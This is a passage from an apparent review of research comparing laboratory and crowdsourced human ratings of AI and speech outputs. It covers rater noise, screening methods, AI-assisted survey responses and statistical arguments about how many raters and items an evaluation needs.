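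MTurk had the closest match, even though Watson and Gkatzia found agreement below chance on that platform. The MTurk team had the strictest entry tests, and 133 of its 327 applicants failed a hearing test. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues suspect that looser screening explains the larger number of mismatches on the other two platforms. This is plausible, but the platforms also differed in recordings, language and research team, so the three tests can't isolate the effect of screening.

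In most of the mismatched conditions, the online listeners gave the higher score. They may have missed faint flaws that were audible in a silent room with professional headphones. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the test. The laboratory is better for detecting small flaws, but most people make calls in ordinary rooms with ordinary equipment, and a flaw they can't hear may not matter to them.

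A second validation had a similar result. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, built free software for running P.808 tests on MTurk and tried it on 50 conditions from an older laboratory study. They repeatedly drew 96 online votes per condition to match the number collected in the laboratory. On average, the online and laboratory scores had a correlation of 0.954 and a rank correlation of 0.923.

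The speech studies also show that crowdsourcing saves money mainly on costs other than paying participants. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues estimate that a typical laboratory test costs about €15,000 and an online one about €2,550. Payments to participants make up only €1,100 to €1,200 of the laboratory cost, and most of the rest goes on staff time and hiring the room. This fits the summary experiment, in which paying the raters cost about the same in both settings.

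### Comparisons that use newer AI systems

The closest recent comparison on AI output also concerns speech. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) tested four codecs, which compress speech for transmission. Two of the codecs used AI to reconstruct the voice. In a MUSHRA test, listeners score several versions of a recording side by side, including an undamaged one and a deliberately poor one. The researchers ran the test with in-house experts, who used wired headphones in a quiet environment, and then on Prolific and MTurk.

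All three groups ranked the codecs in the same order. For individual recordings, the experts' average scores correlated at 0.95 with those from Prolific and at about 0.90 with those from MTurk, whose workers tended to give higher scores. When the researchers repeated the MTurk test several months later, the two sets of MTurk averages correlated at 0.99. Random errors would have lowered that correlation too, so they can't be the main reason the MTurk scores matched the experts' less closely. The MTurk workers seem to have differed from the experts in a consistent way, and collecting more of their ratings would not have closed the gap.

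The experts differed from the online groups in training as well as setting, so the setting may not have caused this difference. Experts can also disagree among themselves. In *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Cutler and Ristea, 2023), crowd workers and experts rated speech that AI models had cleaned up. Across the models, the two groups' scores for overall quality correlated at 0.99, but their scores for "coloration", a distortion of the balance between high and low tones, correlated at only 0.49. The experts agreed poorly with each other on coloration, with an ICC of 0.27 even for their averaged scores, so there was little expert consensus for the crowd to match.

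A search found no 2025 or 2026 studies that gave the same text from current language models to both laboratory and online raters. Some recent work does compare crowd workers with other groups. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) used a language model to score 1,600 summaries from SummEval, an older collection that both experts and crowd workers had rated. The model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average rating of three experts and at 0.04 with the average rating of five crowd workers. The paper draws no conclusions about the raters' skill from this difference, because the experts had a round of discussion to settle disagreements and the crowd workers did not. The comparison also had no laboratory group.

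In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers in the United States labelled texts that the study's own human coders had already labelled. The workers agreed less with the coders than the coders did with one another, on both easy and difficult tasks. The workers were categorising texts, not judging AI outputs, and the comparison was again between different kinds of people rather than settings.

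Researchers still choose settings based on what they expect. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) brought 33 people into a laboratory instead of using crowdsourcing, "to ensure the reliability" of its results. But it also trained them with numerous examples and admitted only those who passed a test on 15 videos or pairs of videos. Online studies can also train and test raters, so even if the ratings are reliable, the laboratory may not be the reason. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) instead recruited listeners on Prolific, followed P.808's quality controls, and recommended headphones without requiring them.

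### Are laboratory ratings less noisy?

The best evidence that individual ratings are noisier online comes from the three pairs of speech tests. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues measured how well each listener's scores correlated with the average of everyone else's. The typical correlation was 0.85 in the laboratories and 0.78 online. Part of this gap is due to the number of ratings each listener gave rather than the setting. Each laboratory listener gave between 200 and 288 ratings, whereas the average online listener gave between 49 and 147. A listener who hears more examples of each condition will have steadier averages, which will correlate better with other people's even if each single rating is just as noisy.

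Confidence intervals allow a fairer comparison because their widths can be calculated for equal numbers of votes. In the laboratories, the average 95% interval around a condition's score was 0.20, 0.31 and 0.26 points wide in the three tests. The formulas that Naderi and colleagues fitted to their online data give widths of 0.23, 0.33 and 0.29 for the same numbers of votes. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so an online test would need about 10 to 30% more votes to be as precise. This estimate is rough and applies to listeners who had passed various checks, but it suggests that laboratory tests of speech are slightly more precise, and that this difference is much smaller than the difference in cost.

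The belief that laboratory ratings are less noisy has less support outside speech. The gesture experiment found no sign of higher agreement in the laboratory, but it was too small to rule out a modest advantage. In the summary experiment, the laboratory and crowd averages matched closely, so with 24 ratings per summary, neither set of averages can have been very noisy. But Iskender and colleagues don't report how much the laboratory participants agreed with one another, so their results can't show which setting had less noise in a single rating. A difference in that noise matters most in evaluations with only three or four raters per item, because averaging so few ratings removes less of it.

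## Where does the noise in crowd ratings come from, and what does filtering it cost?

Crowd ratings are noisy for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Researchers need to replace workers who don't read the text and write better instructions for those who don't understand the question. Much of the evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to a notice on its website. Results from MTurk help in judging past evaluations, but they may not apply to other platforms.

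### Inattention and speed

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had MTurk workers rate 200 very short stories on five-point scales for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. Across their experiments, an average of 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One worker spent a median of 13 seconds, about a quarter of the time the fastest English teacher in the study took.

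MTurk's own timer did not show this because some workers accept many tasks at once and do them one after another, so the clock for later tasks runs while they are still doing earlier ones. MTurk recorded an average of 360 seconds per task for the worker above, but Karpinska and colleagues calculated from the gaps between submissions that the real average was 22 seconds.

Workers who rush can shift the average rating as well as add noise. When the researchers removed the fast workers from one day's ratings of human-written stories, the average coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33.

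Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested attention more directly by highlighting an instruction in a trial summary-rating task that told workers to ignore the questions and choose particular answers. Of 200 MTurk workers, 62 failed this check, although all 200 had approval rates of at least 99%. Excluding those 62 raised the average Krippendorff's alpha from 0.25 to 0.41.

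Expert raters also make mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues asked two teachers to rate again the stories they had disagreed about most. In about 20% of cases, one of the teachers disagreed with their own earlier score and attributed it to a lapse. Because these were the most disputed stories, the usual rate of lapses is probably lower.

### Ratings without a point of comparison

The story experiment mainly tested whether raters could tell good writing from bad. Reddit users had written one set of stories, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had written the other. GPT-2's stories were grammatical but often incoherent, and many quickly drifted from the prompt. Nobody told the teachers that a machine had written these stories.

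| Raters and format | Coherence, human-written | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human-written | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, separately | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| MTurk, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers, separately | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three groups of workers who rated the same human-written stories on different days. Depending on the day, the workers rated these stories a little above GPT-2's or about the same. Three English teachers clearly preferred the human-written stories on coherence, relevance and likability. Neither the workers nor the teachers saw much difference in grammar.

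MTurk workers could also tell human-written stories from GPT-2 stories when they saw one of each side by side. They now gave GPT-2 lower scores, which mainly accounts for the gap between their ratings of the two, and that gap was about two-thirds as large as the teachers'. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous. The teachers said they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most workers rated only one or two.

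This experiment tests expertise and practice more than setting, because the teachers worked online through the same interface as the MTurk workers. The same three teachers rated both sets, a week apart, so they had the added advantage of having read 200 human-written stories before they started on GPT-2's. In the separate format, no MTurk worker rated both kinds. Three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, also preferred the human-written stories, which suggests that recruiting online was not the problem.

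The teachers' agreement was low too. Their alpha for the coherence of human-written stories was 0.14, the same as for the MTurk workers on the day they agreed most. The teachers were not much more expensive, at $187.50 per 200 stories compared with $144 on MTurk.

### Unclear tasks

Some tasks confuse even careful raters. *Factors in Crowdsourcing for Evaluation of Complex Dialogue Systems* (Aicher, Hillmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 70 crowd workers judged lines from computer-generated debates. The workers answered three yes/no questions about each line: whether they understood it, whether it addressed the line it was replying to, and whether it contradicted the speaker's position. Afterwards, 29 of the 70 said at least one of the questions was incomprehensible. The question about the speaker's position seemed to cause the most trouble, and some argumentation experts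 had struggled when they tested the task beforehand.

The ratings diverged so much that the researchers kept only the three raters in each group of seven who agreed most with one another. Selecting raters this way would raise agreement even if all seven had guessed, so the agreement among the remaining three is little evidence of the quality of their ratings.

In another of their studies, 292 people talked with a debating system, some by choosing from menus and others by speaking. Only 35% of users spent long enough on the introduction page to read it and watch the video, which they could easily skip. The researchers excluded 90 people, some for rushing or contradicting themselves and others for reporting problems or saying they didn't know what to do. Excluding the second group may have made the system look better than it was. The system misrecognized about 15% of what people said to it,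 so it caused some of the confusion, which the evaluation should have counted.

Aicher and colleagues recommend instructions that people can't skip and a practice round they must pass. For the most complex tasks, they recommend a supervised on-site study, where someone can answer questions. Being able to ask questions is a stronger reason to use a laboratory than a general belief that people concentrate better there.

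### Pay

There is little direct evidence that low pay causes careless ratings, though it is a popular explanation. Jonell and colleagues' participants were far more attentive than those in the earlier gesture study, but Jonell and colleagues had both raised the pay and made the checks clearer, so the difference can't be attributed to pay alone.

Pay can't explain all of the noise. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, offered people on Prolific and MTurk the same $1.25 for a five-minute survey ($15 an hour). They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using AI to write their answers, compared with 84% on MTurk.

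The way researchers pay raters may matter as much as the amount. Karpinska's team paid 20 cents per story. At that rate, a rater who takes 70 seconds per story, the teachers' average for human-written stories, earns about $10 an hour, and one who takes 13 seconds earns about $55. Doubling the payment would double both figures, so rushing would still earn the most per hour. A bonus for passing attention checks, like the one Jonell and colleagues paid, gives raters a reason to slow down.

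### Surroundings and equipment

The best measurements of the effect of surroundings come from research on speech quality. In *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi, Möller and Mittag (2018) had 56 people rate recordings once in a laboratory and once elsewhere on their own phones. Because the same people rated in both settings, differences between individuals can't explain much of the result. They then compared the average scores with those from an earlier standard laboratory test.

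| Where people listened | Headphones | Rank correlation with the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet laboratory | Their own | 0.97 |
| Quiet laboratory | Professional | 0.96 |
| Laboratory with recorded café noise | Their own | 0.74 |
| Living room | Their own | 0.90 |
| Real café | Their own | 0.77 |
| Anywhere they chose | Their own | 0.91 |

Background noise mattered much more than equipment. In the quiet room, people's own headphones did as well as professional ones. When participants could choose where to work, their scores matched the standard test about as well as scores from a living room did, so most probably chose somewhere fairly quiet. Noise consistently covered up flaws in quiet recordings, so people outside the laboratory tended to overrate those recordings.

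The figures probably exaggerate the usual gap between settings. The researchers chose 12 of the 20 types of recording because crowd and laboratory scores for them had differed significantly in earlier work. Noise should affect text raters less because they don't need to hear faint flaws, although it can still distract them.

### False locations

Some workers pretend to be in another country to take tasks restricted to it, for example by controlling a computer there through a remote-desktop connection. In video tests, this also damages the ratings, because the connection compresses the video again before the worker sees it.

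Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, found a simple way to detect remote desktop connections. Browsers turn off some visual effects during a remote session, and a web page can read that setting. Over six months, 68% of 1,834 MTurk workers who were supposedly in the United States used a remote desktop at least once. In a similar check of 3,180 people on Prolific, the figure was 3%.

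In a test with 46 workers, those on remote desktops gave significantly different scores for six of the seven levels of blurring and five of the nine levels of freezing. They failed to notice even severe freezing, perhaps because they blamed their own connection. A remote desktop shouldn't change the text a worker reads, but a worker using one may not have the language skills or background the researchers wanted.

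Xu and Malkin found another sign of false identity. About 41% of their MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. People may have been working together, or one person may have been using several accounts. In either case, there would have been fewer independent raters than accounts.

Researchers have sometimes blamed bots for poor answers that people gave. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* presents a 2022 paper by Webb and Tangney as an extreme case, since it attributed all but 3% of its responses to bots. Later papers dispute this and attribute most poor answers to people.

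### Raters who let an AI answer

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Chatbots summarise text easily, so workers had an obvious reason to use one. Newer estimates range from 1% to over 80%, mainly because they cover different platforms and count different things.

In surveys from summer 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged 84% of participants on MTurk and 8% on Prolific for repeatedly pasting in text or admitting that they used AI. The flags don't prove AI use, and some of the people who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67% of the flagged participants answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Three leading chatbots all got it right, so many of the flagged people probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through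 the rest.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the times of the chats to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, the heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

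The true rate could be higher than 1%, because about three-quarters of these workers regularly used other AI services, which the study could not observe. It could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users may turn to AI more often than other workers do. Even so, 1% is far below the estimates of a third or more.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions, or about 0.5% of all submissions, involved answers from a fixed set, such as choices and ratings. AI assistance is hard to detect in these answers because a rating of 4 out of 5 has no wording to examine. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and broke a clear ban on AI in the instructions.

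Some people go further and have an AI agent complete the whole task. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on MTurk and in 1% or less elsewhere. These agents behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like language models. Differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers were several times more important than agents.

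*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. A failed test doesn't prove that an AI agent responded. Some of the online failures could be due to inattention, since people may be more careful in person than at home.

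Prolific has responded with two checks. The first, released in May 2025, looks for AI-written text, according to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*. The second, launched in February 2026, looks for non-human behaviour throughout a study, according to Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, in *AI agent debate*. If an agent gets through, Prolific refunds twice the cost of the response. Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that, in one test, Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Gordon, who led that work, is a Prolific employee, and the test covered only five AI systems, one of them built by Prolific.

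Neither check is well suited to catching someone who asks a chatbot for a rating and then clicks the answer by hand, because the first examines only written answers and the second looks for software. Detecting AI use from the answers alone is also difficult. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that fully AI-written answers were detectable, but detection was close to chance when an agent completed the survey in the role of a particular person.

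AI answers can also raise agreement. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected AI answers were more alike than the others. Raters who ask the same chatbot about the same item may well agree for that reason, and a researcher who relies on agreement scores could mistake them for the best raters.

### How researchers screen raters

Researchers usually filter raters by work history first. On MTurk, they could require a minimum number of approved tasks and a minimum approval rate. Karpinska and colleagues added these filters one at a time and saw little improvement until they also required workers to be in an English-speaking country, which raised alpha for grammar from 0.05 to 0.21. But when they repeated the task on another day with all the filters in place, alpha was −0.03. Approval rates are a weak filter because researchers seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that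 95% of MTurk workers had an approval rate of at least 98%.

The next step is a qualification test, like the trial task that Iskender and colleagues gave their crowd workers. Attention checks then test whether people are reading. Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, so a pass no longer shows that a person did the work. Open-ended questions may still help. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users described it as a sphere or spherical, while most other people answered "round" or "circle".

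Control items, also called gold questions, are items with known answers that researchers mix into the real task. Naderi and Cutler found that some workers had learned to cheat on them. They retested 26 suspected cheaters with pairs of videos in which one was clearly worse. Fifteen passed the ordinary pairs but failed when the researchers made the worse video's file larger. These workers had apparently been comparing file sizes instead of watching the videos.

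The design of the control items had a large effect on the results. In one test, workers compared original videos with lightly compressed copies that should have looked the same, on a scale from −3 to +3. The copies scored −1.60 with no control items and −1.92 with the first set of control items, so that set didn't help. With redesigned control items, which filtered out 39% of submissions, the copies scored −0.09.

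Finally, researchers can exclude ratings after the work is finished. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 276 MTurk workers who had passed only basic work-history filters and whose alpha was 0.08. Removing people who had worked too fast or done too few tasks made almost no difference. MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of their answers, raised alpha to 0.75 on its strictest setting, but only 7.6% of the workers remained, and 12 of the 30 tasks had no ratings left.

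### A test that 6% of workers passed

Zhang and colleagues selected workers in advance, in two steps, to avoid paying for ratings they would later discard. The first step was a training and qualification task on six aspects of a summary, including grammar, faithfulness to the article and whether it captured the most important information. Of the 200 workers, eight made no mistakes and 18 made one. These 26 could go on to the second step, which involved rating 40 summaries and took about an hour. Twelve finished it, or 6% of the original 200.

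The researchers then gave these 12 a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries. Eight completed it, with an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for the 276 less carefully selected workers. Eight people from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted workers, reached 0.51 on the same task. Selection cost $514 in total, or about $43 for each of the 12.

High agreement among the selected workers did not show that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. This range is too wide to show whether the workers agreed with the experts fairly well or not at all.

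The process was also hard on the workers who failed. The qualification task paid $1, which came to only $2 an hour, and most of the people who did it got no further work from the study.

### What screening removes

A common objection to screening is that it selects people who agree with the researchers. Zhang's qualification task is open to this objection because its answer key was the researchers' own ratings. Readers can reasonably disagree about which information in an article is most important, but raters failed after two disagreements with the researchers. Iskender's trial task had a similar problem because it used linguists' scores as the answer key. If such a test removes people with different standards, the remaining raters will agree more even if they are no more careful than the people removed.

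The usual reply is that a test can use only questions with clear right answers. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) took this approach in a study of how AI image generators handle words with two meanings, such as "bat". Raters marked which meanings appeared in each picture, and their training and exam used only tasks with unambiguous answers.

| Stage | People remaining |
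|---|---|
| Began training | 7,765 |
| Passed training, with at least 3 of 5 correct | 6,477 |
| Finished the exam | 5,297 |
| Passed the exam, with at least 18 of 21 correct | 1,138 |

About 15% of the people who began were admitted to the main task, though the paper elsewhere gives the number of annotators as 1,436, which would be 18%. Control items in the main task later led to the removal of 455 people.

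The reply answers the objection about taste, because someone who can't see that a picture shows a baseball bat and no animal isn't expressing a minority opinion. But a test with clear answers can still change who does the rating. It may favour people who read instructions easily, know the language well or have time for an unpaid or badly paid exam. More than 1,100 people who passed Kaskov's training never finished the exam, and they may have left for reasons unrelated to their ability.

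Of the 7,765 people who began, 1,138 passed, a loss of 85%. If people from every background were equally likely to pass, the remaining group would be about as varied as the original one. Kaskov and colleagues present the variety of crowd workers as a key advantage of crowdsourcing, but they don't report pass rates by background, so we can't tell from their study how much of that variety remained.

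Filtering raters by country removes some variety by design. In Karpinska's study, workers outside the main English-speaking countries rated the coherence of human-written stories 3.45 on average, compared with 3.92 or more for workers inside them. Some of the difference may come from weaker English and some from different expectations of a story, and the filter removes both.

Strict screening can also leave a crowd smaller than a laboratory group. Zhang's process ended with eight raters, a third as many as in each of Jonell's groups, and Naderi and Cutler's later video tests averaged only 21 people per run on MTurk. Detection methods also misclassify people. Naderi and Cutler devised a second remote-desktop check, based on what people see in two pairs of videos and how smoothly the videos play. In testing, 86% of the people it cleared were working locally, but it rejected 35% of local workers.

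Some platforms need less of this filtering than others. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than people on MTurk or in a pool of undergraduates. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, also found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. They recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and then inviting back only the people who gave good data. If researchers record everyone's background in the first study, they can check whether the people they invite back resemble the original group.

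## How many crowd raters make up for the noise?

Researchers who don't want to discard most of their raters can recruit more people and average their scores. The number of raters they need depends on how noisy the ratings are, and on whether they want a reliable score for each item or only to know which system is better.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose each rating is the average score that the whole population of raters would give the item, plus the individual rater's error. This "error" includes differences in taste as well as noise, because an unusual taste also moves a score away from the population's average. Let S be the variance of these averages across items, and E the variance of the errors.

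If two people rate the same items, their ratings have only the first part in common. The correlation between them is therefore:

r₁ = S / (S + E)

Averaging n ratings per item leaves S unchanged and, if the errors are independent, divides E by n. The averages of two separate groups of n raters will then correlate at S / (S + E/n). Combining the two equations gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the correlation between single raters:

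rₙ = n × r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

Spearman and Brown each published the formula in 1910, and psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test would be with more questions. Here, raters take the place of questions. Textbooks usually derive the formula for "parallel" questions, which are interchangeable. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, proved that long tests don't need this assumption if the questions are a random sample and their errors are uncorrelated. By the same reasoning, raters in a large crowd can differ in how careful they are, as long as their errors are independent.

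### Ten raters per summary

Iskender and colleagues randomly split the crowd workers for each summary into two groups of 12, and the groups' scores for overall quality correlated at 0.874 on average. This implies a correlation between two single workers of 0.874 / (12 − 11 × 0.874), or about 0.37. The table uses the same method for ratings of the original forum posts' usefulness, which were less consistent.

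| Workers per summary | Overall quality | Usefulness of the original posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 12 (observed) | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

For overall quality, most of the improvement comes from the first ten workers, which fits Iskender and colleagues' advice to use around ten or more per summary. But the right number depends on the question. Ratings of the posts' usefulness would need about 41 workers to reach the 0.85 that ten reach for overall quality.

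Three other crowd workers had rated each summary in an earlier experiment, so the researchers could also check how well three workers do. They compared those ratings with the first three of the 24 later ones. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 across six questions, a little below the 0.63 that the formula predicts for overall quality. When they instead drew three of the 24 at random, 100 times, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.75. A team that runs a three-worker study gets only one such draw and can't tell where in that range it falls.

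The formula is only approximate here, for several reasons. The earlier workers, unlike the later ones, rated two summaries per task and never saw the original posts. Iskender and colleagues had also used the earlier ratings to choose the 50 summaries, which widened the spread of those scores, including the part due to chance. Each of the 46 workers rated many summaries, so errors on different summaries weren't independent. The researchers also calculated rank correlations, whereas the formula applies to ordinary ones.

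### Why many noisy raters can beat a few careful ones

Ten raters per item is sensible advice when each item needs its own score. A comparison between systems can be reliable with fewer, because errors also average out across items. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had Prolific workers judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four from AI systems and one reference. Three people judged each summary. They tested two qualities, coherence and repetition, with two rating formats, and used 60 people for each of the four combinations.

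Agreement was low, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.43. Steen and Markert repeatedly split the judgements into halves that shared no raters or articles. The systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. These correlations come from only five averages, and some of the systems were far apart in quality, so closely matched systems would probably give less stable results.

A short formula shows why the total number of raters matters so much. Suppose raters see outputs from systems A and B side by side and score how much better A's is. If another team reruns the evaluation on the same outputs with new raters, the result can change because the new raters have different tastes or because individual scores are noisy:

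variance of the measured difference ≈ (variance of raters' preferences / number of raters) + (noise variance / number of ratings)

The variance of raters' preferences measures how much people differ in their lasting preference for system A over system B. It excludes differences in harshness. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that these differences cancel out when each person judges both systems, because a harsh rater marks both down.

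The example below uses invented values. Every evaluation has 300 ratings, the preference variance is 0.04, and crowd ratings have twice the noise variance of laboratory ratings. The last column shows the chance that the worse system scores higher if the true difference is 0.1 points.

| Raters | Ratings per person | Noise variance | Standard error | Chance of the wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
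| 3 in a laboratory | 100 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 10 in a crowd | 30 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 12% |
| 100 in a crowd | 3 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 100 in a laboratory | 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1% |

For the three laboratory raters, the variance is 0.04/3 + 0.5/300 = 0.015, so the standard error is 0.12. Almost 90% of that variance comes from sampling only three people's tastes. Even if they rated enough outputs to average out the noise, the standard error would still be above 0.11.

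The 100 laboratory raters do best, so the gain comes from the number of raters, not the platform. Crowdsourcing helps because it is much easier to find 100 people who will give three ratings each online than in a laboratory. Because crowd ratings are noisier, the crowd of 100 would have to give 600 ratings to match the precision of the 100 laboratory raters.

A few careful raters can also give a more precise estimate than a large crowd. If everyone had the same preference between the systems, the first term would be zero, and the standard error would be 0.04 for the three laboratory raters and 0.06 for the crowd of 100. With the other values unchanged, the two designs have equal standard errors at a preference variance of about 0.005. A small, careful group is therefore better suited to checking facts with clear answers than to judging style.

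Many researchers overlook the first term when they test for significance. They treat 300 ratings from three people as 300 independent opinions. In the example above, this would give a standard error of about 0.04 instead of 0.12, and the test would show a "significant" difference between equally good systems about half the time. Steen and Markert simulated this mistake using the variation in their own data, and found that standard tests produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should. They recommend mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between raters and between documents.

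Readers often can't check for this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries from papers published between 2017 and 2019. Only 26 fully described how the work was divided among raters, including six of the 49 crowdsourced evaluations. Without that description, a reader may not be able to tell whether three ratings for each of 100 summaries came from three people or from 300.

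Small differences between systems are hard to detect even with a correct analysis. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used simulations to estimate what typical evaluations can detect. Even when ratings varied relatively little, evaluations of 100 items needed ten or more ratings per item to have adequate power to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

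### What averaging can't remove

Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. A bias that all raters share remains however many raters there are, and it distorts a comparison if it affects some systems more than others. For example, the crowd in Iskender's study was harsher than the experts mainly on the TextRank summaries. If the crowd was wrong, its ratings would have made TextRank look worse than it was in a comparison with human-made summaries.

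Careless or dishonest raters add noise and can also shrink the measured gap between systems. Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer system A, but 30% of the votes come from people who click at random. A's share falls to 57%. A still leads, but researchers need about twice as many votes to detect the smaller lead.

If those people always click the left-hand option instead, A gets 72% of the vote when it is always on the left. When it is always on the right, it gets 42% and the wrong system wins. Randomising which side each system appears on returns A's expected share to 57%, whereas adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help. But randomising the sides won't stop someone who can recognise a system's outputs and wants it to win.

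Even a weak correlation between raters' errors limits the value of a large crowd. If errors correlate at 0.05, 100 raters are worth only 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 17 independent ones, and no crowd is worth more than 20. Errors could easily correlate more strongly than this among raters who consult the same chatbot.

### More raters or more items?

A researcher who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one for each of 1,000 items or ten for each of 100. If the aim is to rank systems, most of the evidence favours rating more items.

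*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this with machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, and the researchers converted the errors into scores. The translations came from 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings.

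They compared designs by their stable ranking probability. To calculate it, they took pairs of simulated studies with the same design and measured the share of pairs in which every significant difference in the first study went in the same direction in the second. For example, if the first study finds that A is significantly better than B and that C is significantly better than D, the pair counts only if the second study puts both A above B and C above D, although those differences needn't be significant.

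One weakness of this stability measure is that a study with no significant differences passes automatically, so a design could score well by detecting very little. But Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusions with about a dozen other measures.

Rating each translation of n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating each translation of half as many documents twice. The variance formula helps explain this. If a rerun uses new items as well as new raters, the formula has a third term, which is the variance across items of the difference between systems, divided by the number of items. With a fixed total number of ratings, doubling the ratings per item halves the number of items, which doubles this term. The other two terms don't change if the number of raters stays the same.

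How translations were assigned to raters mattered even more. For German, having the same person rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking, compared with assigning translations without any such rule. Otherwise, one system may get more than its share of lenient raters.

For German, rankings were more stable when the translators divided the work equally, but for Chinese they were more stable when a few translators did most of it. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares. They suspect the Chinese result arose because the translators disagreed unusually strongly about individual documents, even though they mostly agreed on the overall ranking.

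These raters were professionals, and the study had at most three ratings per item, so the results may not apply to noisier crowds. But Steen and Markert also found, using their Prolific data, that for a fixed budget, one judgement per summary gave more reliable comparisons between systems than several.

In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) simulated workers who chose between two systems until one was ahead with high confidence. In the easiest case, the simulated workers picked the better system about 61% of the time.

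| Who judged each item | Average number of judgements needed |
|---|---|
| One random worker | 338 |
| The same worker throughout | 344 |
| Two workers, plus a third if they disagreed | 461 |
| Five workers, majority vote | 722 |
| Seven workers, majority vote | 866 |

Majority voting wastes information, because a four-to-three vote counts the same as a unanimous one. The simulation makes relying on one worker look safer than it is. Its workers differed in ability but not in taste, so none consistently preferred the weaker system, and none were dishonest.

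More raters per item become useful when a benchmark is meant to capture how opinion is divided. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks that test how closely two models' answers match people's labels for items such as social media comments. They fitted statistical distributions to five sets of real labels and used them to simulate people and two models, one that answered just as people did and one that was slightly worse. They then looked for the smallest number of human labels needed to tell the two models apart.

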